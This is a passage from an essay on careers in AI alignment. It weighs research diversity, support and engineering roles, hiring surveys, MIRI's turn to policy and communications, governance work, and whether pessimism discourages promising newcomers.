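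The 64% depends on the paths failing independently, which is optimistic for people who learned from the same mentors and read the same forums. Suppose there is a 50% chance they all share a mistake that makes every path fail, and that otherwise each path has a 10% chance of working. Any single path still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of the twenty works falls to 44%. Adding twenty more people who share the same possible mistake raises it only to 49%, while forty independent paths would give 87%.

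Funders would therefore gain more from a wider range of thinking than from more people who think alike. Wentworth wants physicists who enter alignment to form a mostly separate community, so that the existing field does not draw them towards easy problems. Separation would also make them less likely to repeat the field's mistakes, although they would presumably have blind spots of their own.

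## What supporting, engineering and governance roles contribute

Someone who cannot solve the hard problems might still help a person who can. Soares makes this point in the essay where he argues that direction-setters do not stack. He thinks operations staff and other helpers could make one direction-setter about twice as fast. In his crude model, where every direction takes 30 years, that would save 15 years, while extra direction-setters would save none. If directions instead take anywhere from 20 to 40 years, the fastest of a hundred independent direction-setters would need slightly more than 20 years on average, while a single one with good support would average 15.

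The factor of two is a guess, though, and it applies only to the work that remains. If a direction-setter is already 20 years into a 30-year project, support saves five years. There may also be few support jobs. Soares counted three to six people doing the foundational research he approves of. If each could use five helpers, there would be 15 to 30 jobs, far fewer than there are newcomers.

Support work is worth much less if the research direction is wrong. Between 2017 and 2020, MIRI put most of its effort into a new, engineering-heavy research programme. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, Soares wrote in December 2020 that the programme had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. Working twice as fast might have revealed the failure sooner and freed people to try something else, but it would not have saved 15 years on the way to a solution.

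A helper therefore has to choose whom to help. If one direction in twenty would work, a helper who chooses at random has a 5% chance of speeding up a success. Helpers can change direction more easily than direction-setters, because they can change jobs without abandoning years of their own ideas. But choosing well requires some ability to recognise promising work, which the field lacks according to premise 3.

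MIRI itself has looked for helpers. In 2022 it published an old essay by Yudkowsky on what a responsible AGI project would need, and a staff member explained in the comments whom MIRI wanted to hire. Its first priority was people who could generate promising new alignment ideas. Its second was executives who understood what MIRI was trying to do and could run large alignment projects mostly on their own. Yudkowsky had a handful of ideas that seemed worth pursuing, but they needed leaders who could grasp the point of an idea without constantly asking him. This kind of support is demanding, and people who can provide it may be nearly as rare as people who can set a direction.

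The advice to everybody else was more encouraging than the pessimist argument might suggest. People with research ideas should post them publicly, and MIRI would think it crazy not to fund anyone whose ideas had any hope of working. People who fitted neither description could apply to Redwood Research, whose alignment work MIRI liked and which wanted engineers much more than MIRI did.

### Whom research organisations want to hire

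The MATS training programme sorts researchers into three types. Connectors start new research directions, often by linking theory to experiments on current models. Iterators run experiments quickly, usually within a direction someone else has set. Amplifiers know enough to do research but contribute more by managing people and projects or by communicating.

In early 2024, MATS interviewed 31 senior researchers, funders and other leading figures in AI safety. The safety teams at large AI companies most wanted experienced iterators, because they had a backlog of experiments to run. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also wanted iterators, while those with ten to thirty most wanted amplifiers. Few wanted more connectors, although academics valued them more than others did. Many interviewees asked for about fifty iterators, ten amplifiers to manage them, and one or two connectors.

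Newcomers who will never set a research direction may still be able to contribute. MATS thought that each of the interviewees' research programmes could probably absorb more than a hundred iterators if it had enough managers and money. Engineers also matter to interpretability, the area that both Soares and Wentworth exempt from their harshest criticism. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team said that one of the team's recent papers would have been impossible without research engineers.

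A pessimist can read the same interviews differently. Most small organisations exist to pursue one connector's idea, so they have little use for a second connector. One reader compared asking them about connectors to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Funders said they would rather support work in a few existing directions than in many speculative new ones, which is roughly what Wentworth's account of the field would predict. Hiring demand also shows what organisations want, which may not be what lowers the risk. An AI company might hire iterators because their work makes its chatbot more reliable and easier to sell.

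By late 2025 the difficulty of getting hired had become more prominent. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of that year, and found that organisations had too few senior people to supervise newcomers, so they hired very selectively and mostly chose people who needed little supervision. Because "every professor says their students are brilliant", they relied most on having worked directly with the candidate or on praise from a colleague they trusted.

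Limited supervision reduces how much one more newcomer adds. Suppose an organisation can supervise two juniors and already has a hundred good applicants. If one more applies and gets a place, the organisation gains only the difference between that person's work and the work of whoever would otherwise have been hired. Someone who can supervise others adds more. In a discussion of the 2024 study, MATS estimated that one manager makes room for five to ten more iterators, and is worth perhaps 2.5 to 5 employees if the organisation could not otherwise have hired them.

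### How long iterators will be useful

The organisations in the later study still mostly wanted iterators for technical research. But most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, because AI would do more of the daily experimental work. Organisations also expected their need for juniors to carry out technical tasks to fall over two to five years. Senior engineers already got more out of AI tools than juniors, because they noticed when AI-written code was badly designed. Juniors often accepted it and built systems that somebody later had to rewrite.

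These are impressions from interviews. When a reader asked how well the 2024 findings had held up, MATS replied that it had not specifically checked. Developments in 2026 partly support the forecast. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic said in June that its model Claude could handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, and that people made under 10% of decisions about direction. In November, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #193*, quoted a warning in the company's stock-market filing that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI.

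Researchers who tested AI agents on whole AI research projects reported in July 2026 that the agents could do the engineering but struggled with other critical parts of the work. They saw the same failures when they repeated the test with a second model and different supporting software.

This is early evidence, but it fits the expectation that AI will replace iterators before connectors. Agents can already do much of the engineering that an organisation would hire a junior iterator to do. Someone who spends three years becoming a competent iterator may find that most of these jobs are gone, whether or not the pessimists are right about alignment.

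### Why MIRI turned to policy and communications

MIRI's founders set it up in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. It turned to alignment around 2003, after Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was wrong. In 2023 it made policy and communications its main work and kept a smaller research effort.

MIRI thought it very unlikely that alignment research would progress quickly enough to prevent extinction, so it wanted governments to agree to halt work on smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. Failing that, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical capacity to stop a dangerous project later.

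MIRI had long thought such an agreement was even less realistic than a technical solution. It changed its mind partly because it had become less hopeful about technical work, and partly because the public and policymakers had reacted better than it expected. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* calling for a shutdown was the magazine's most-read page for a week, and at a US Senate forum, senators took notes while attendees gave their probabilities of doom. MIRI still considered policy work very unlikely to succeed, but it knew of no plan with better odds.

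Within MIRI, Lisa Thiergart disagreed. In a footnote to the strategy update, she argued that research remained MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and that regulators and AI companies lacked well-grounded technical arguments more than they lacked public appeals. She wanted MIRI to work on questions such as how to write safety standards that regulators can measure. Such work would give technically trained newcomers something useful to do without asking them to align a superintelligence.

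A pause also helps only if somebody uses the time. A reader of MIRI's June newsletter (2024) asked why MIRI did not want to sponsor research on the problems it thought people must solve, and was told that it still sponsored some. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather use the time to make people more intelligent and leave alignment to those people, so their version of the plan has less room for today's alignment researchers than Thiergart's does.

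MIRI's recent recruiting reflects the change. In December 2025, MIRI advertised for two to eight people for its communications team, including writers, a social media manager and an analyst to track which messages work. It also wanted more people for technical governance, which covers questions such as how to verify that countries are keeping an agreement. A main purpose of an eight-week fellowship in 2026 was to find full-time staff for the technical governance team (yams, peterbarnett and colleagues, *Announcing*, 2025). A lack of money had limited these plans, but early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million (MIRI, *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*, 2026).

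By September 2026, Yudkowsky and colleagues were writing that "we need all hands on deck". Alongside this, they offered readers free copies of their book to pass on to friends, so they wanted help from people other than researchers too.

### What newcomers can do outside alignment research

Governance work requires its own skills. Employers told MATS Research that many technically strong candidates do not know which government agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or how officials make policy. Candidates also need to explain technical matters to non-experts and work patiently with people they disagree with. The study included only a few governance interviews. The employers wanted candidates to learn by working in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks, because reading alone does not teach these skills. The missing skills are therefore scarce but teachable,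 unlike the ability Yudkowsky describes.

Employers also value people who can accept partial victories. That may be awkward for someone who shares MIRI's view that only an international halt would be enough, although MIRI would welcome an off switch, which is a partial victory.

Contributions to this sort of work can add up. *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (Ishual, 2026) describes a year of briefing Canadian lawmakers for ControlAI, a campaign group. Ishual, a former safety scientist in Yoshua Bengio's research group, personally briefed more than 135 of them, and more than 40 parliamentarians now publicly support the group's statement. A second person could have briefed another hundred lawmakers without waiting for the first to finish. But signing a statement commits a lawmaker to little, and a senior scientist is not a typical newcomer.

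People can also do communications work badly. rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, complained that MIRI's November 2026 advertising campaign neither defined superintelligence nor explained why it threatens anyone. But communications is easier to learn and improve than technical alignment, because a campaigner can show an advertisement to a hundred strangers next week and ask what they understood, while nobody can yet test an alignment method on a superintelligence. Still, anything a campaigner can measure is far from the final goal, and somebody who counts views or signatures because they are easy to count could be streetlighting as much as Bob is.

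Other useful jobs require neither research talent nor a taste for politics. Cold Takes' *Jobs that can help with the most important century* lists information security among them, since it could stop a careless group from stealing and running a powerful model. It also warns that somebody will almost certainly consider any work in this area useless or harmful. For people who cannot change jobs, Wiblin (2026) recommends public pressure in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*. Large majorities in several countries already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but they do not yet care enough about the issue to frighten politicians.

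If premise 1 is true, none of this work solves alignment, but it could give someone else more time to do so. The pessimists' own plan also depends on people doing this work.

### Whether to recruit broadly or narrowly

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth objects to recruiting through student clubs because most of their members lack the skill for the hard problems. The best defence of this objection is that unskilled entrants affect the field as a group, even if nobody has to read their papers. Entrants later become mentors, reviewers and grant advisers, and their idea of good work becomes the field's. If most of them can make progress only on easy problems, they will tell the few who could do better that easy problems are the right ones. The separate community Wentworth wants for physicists, with its own venues, would protect those few from this pressure.

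Programme builders can answer that nobody knows how to pick the right people in advance. Employers told MATS in interviews that even three months of supervised research often fail to show whether someone can work independently. Connectors are especially hard to hire from outside, because the best way to learn to think about AI safety is to spend a long time doing it with others. A programme that admits many people can watch them for longer and keep the best, and those who turn out to be engineers, managers or policy advisers are useful too. Wentworth says skill is what matters, and a filter based on credentials would have rejected him, but selecting for skill still requires someone to judge it.

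Mentors are scarce, so with a broad intake, every weak entrant uses time that a stronger one could have had. Some organisations suggested four-week work trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many candidates and keep only a few. But short trials could worsen the problem Wentworth describes. After four weeks, Bob would have some results from debate to show his assessor, while Alice would have a half-finished explanation of why ELK is hard. To choose Alice, assessors would have to give credit for that explanation, and many would probably prefer Bob.

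Another argument, which doesn't fully belong to either camp, is that the field needs people with more varied backgrounds. One critic of MIRI's new strategy estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, and that many of them had similar backgrounds. In the late nineteenth century, physicists spent decades searching for the ether because they were committed to the idea of absolute rest. Lorentz and Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity but still did not take the final step. A field in that position can look hopeless until someone arrives with different concepts. This is a reason to look beyond student clubs for effective altruists, but also a reason not to replace them with a community made up entirely of physicists.

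### Whether pessimism discourages the wrong people

The same critic worried that a "miasma of generalized hopelessness" would make people less likely to attempt original work. A reader of Christiano's reply to *AGI Ruin* told Yudkowsky that when someone of his standing writes that other people's efforts are mostly noise, many conclude that they should keep quiet even if they think they have a solution. One researcher listed his disagreements with *AGI Ruin* privately and shared them only after Christiano published a similar list.

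Careful people who take criticism seriously are the most likely to believe a warning that their thinking is no good, while overconfident people ignore it. The warning could therefore drive away some of the best candidates, reducing the average quality of those who remain as well as their number. It could also weaken the ability Yudkowsky is looking for, because people who notice dangers unprompted have to trust their own thoughts enough to pursue them.

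Yudkowsky asked the researcher why he had kept the list private, and wrote that people who disagree should speak up, especially if they think they have solutions. Another reader trusted Yudkowsky's judgment more because he made no effort to be polite. If the pessimists are right, a gentler message would also do harm by keeping people on research that cannot help when they could be doing something else.

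All of this evidence is anecdotal, and another reader guessed that most people who stay silent do so for ordinary reasons, such as doubting that they have anything to add. Even if the pessimists are right about the typical newcomer, that is weak evidence about any particular idea. A newcomer would learn more by working on the idea for three months and then getting criticism from someone who understands the problem than by looking at how newcomers do on average.
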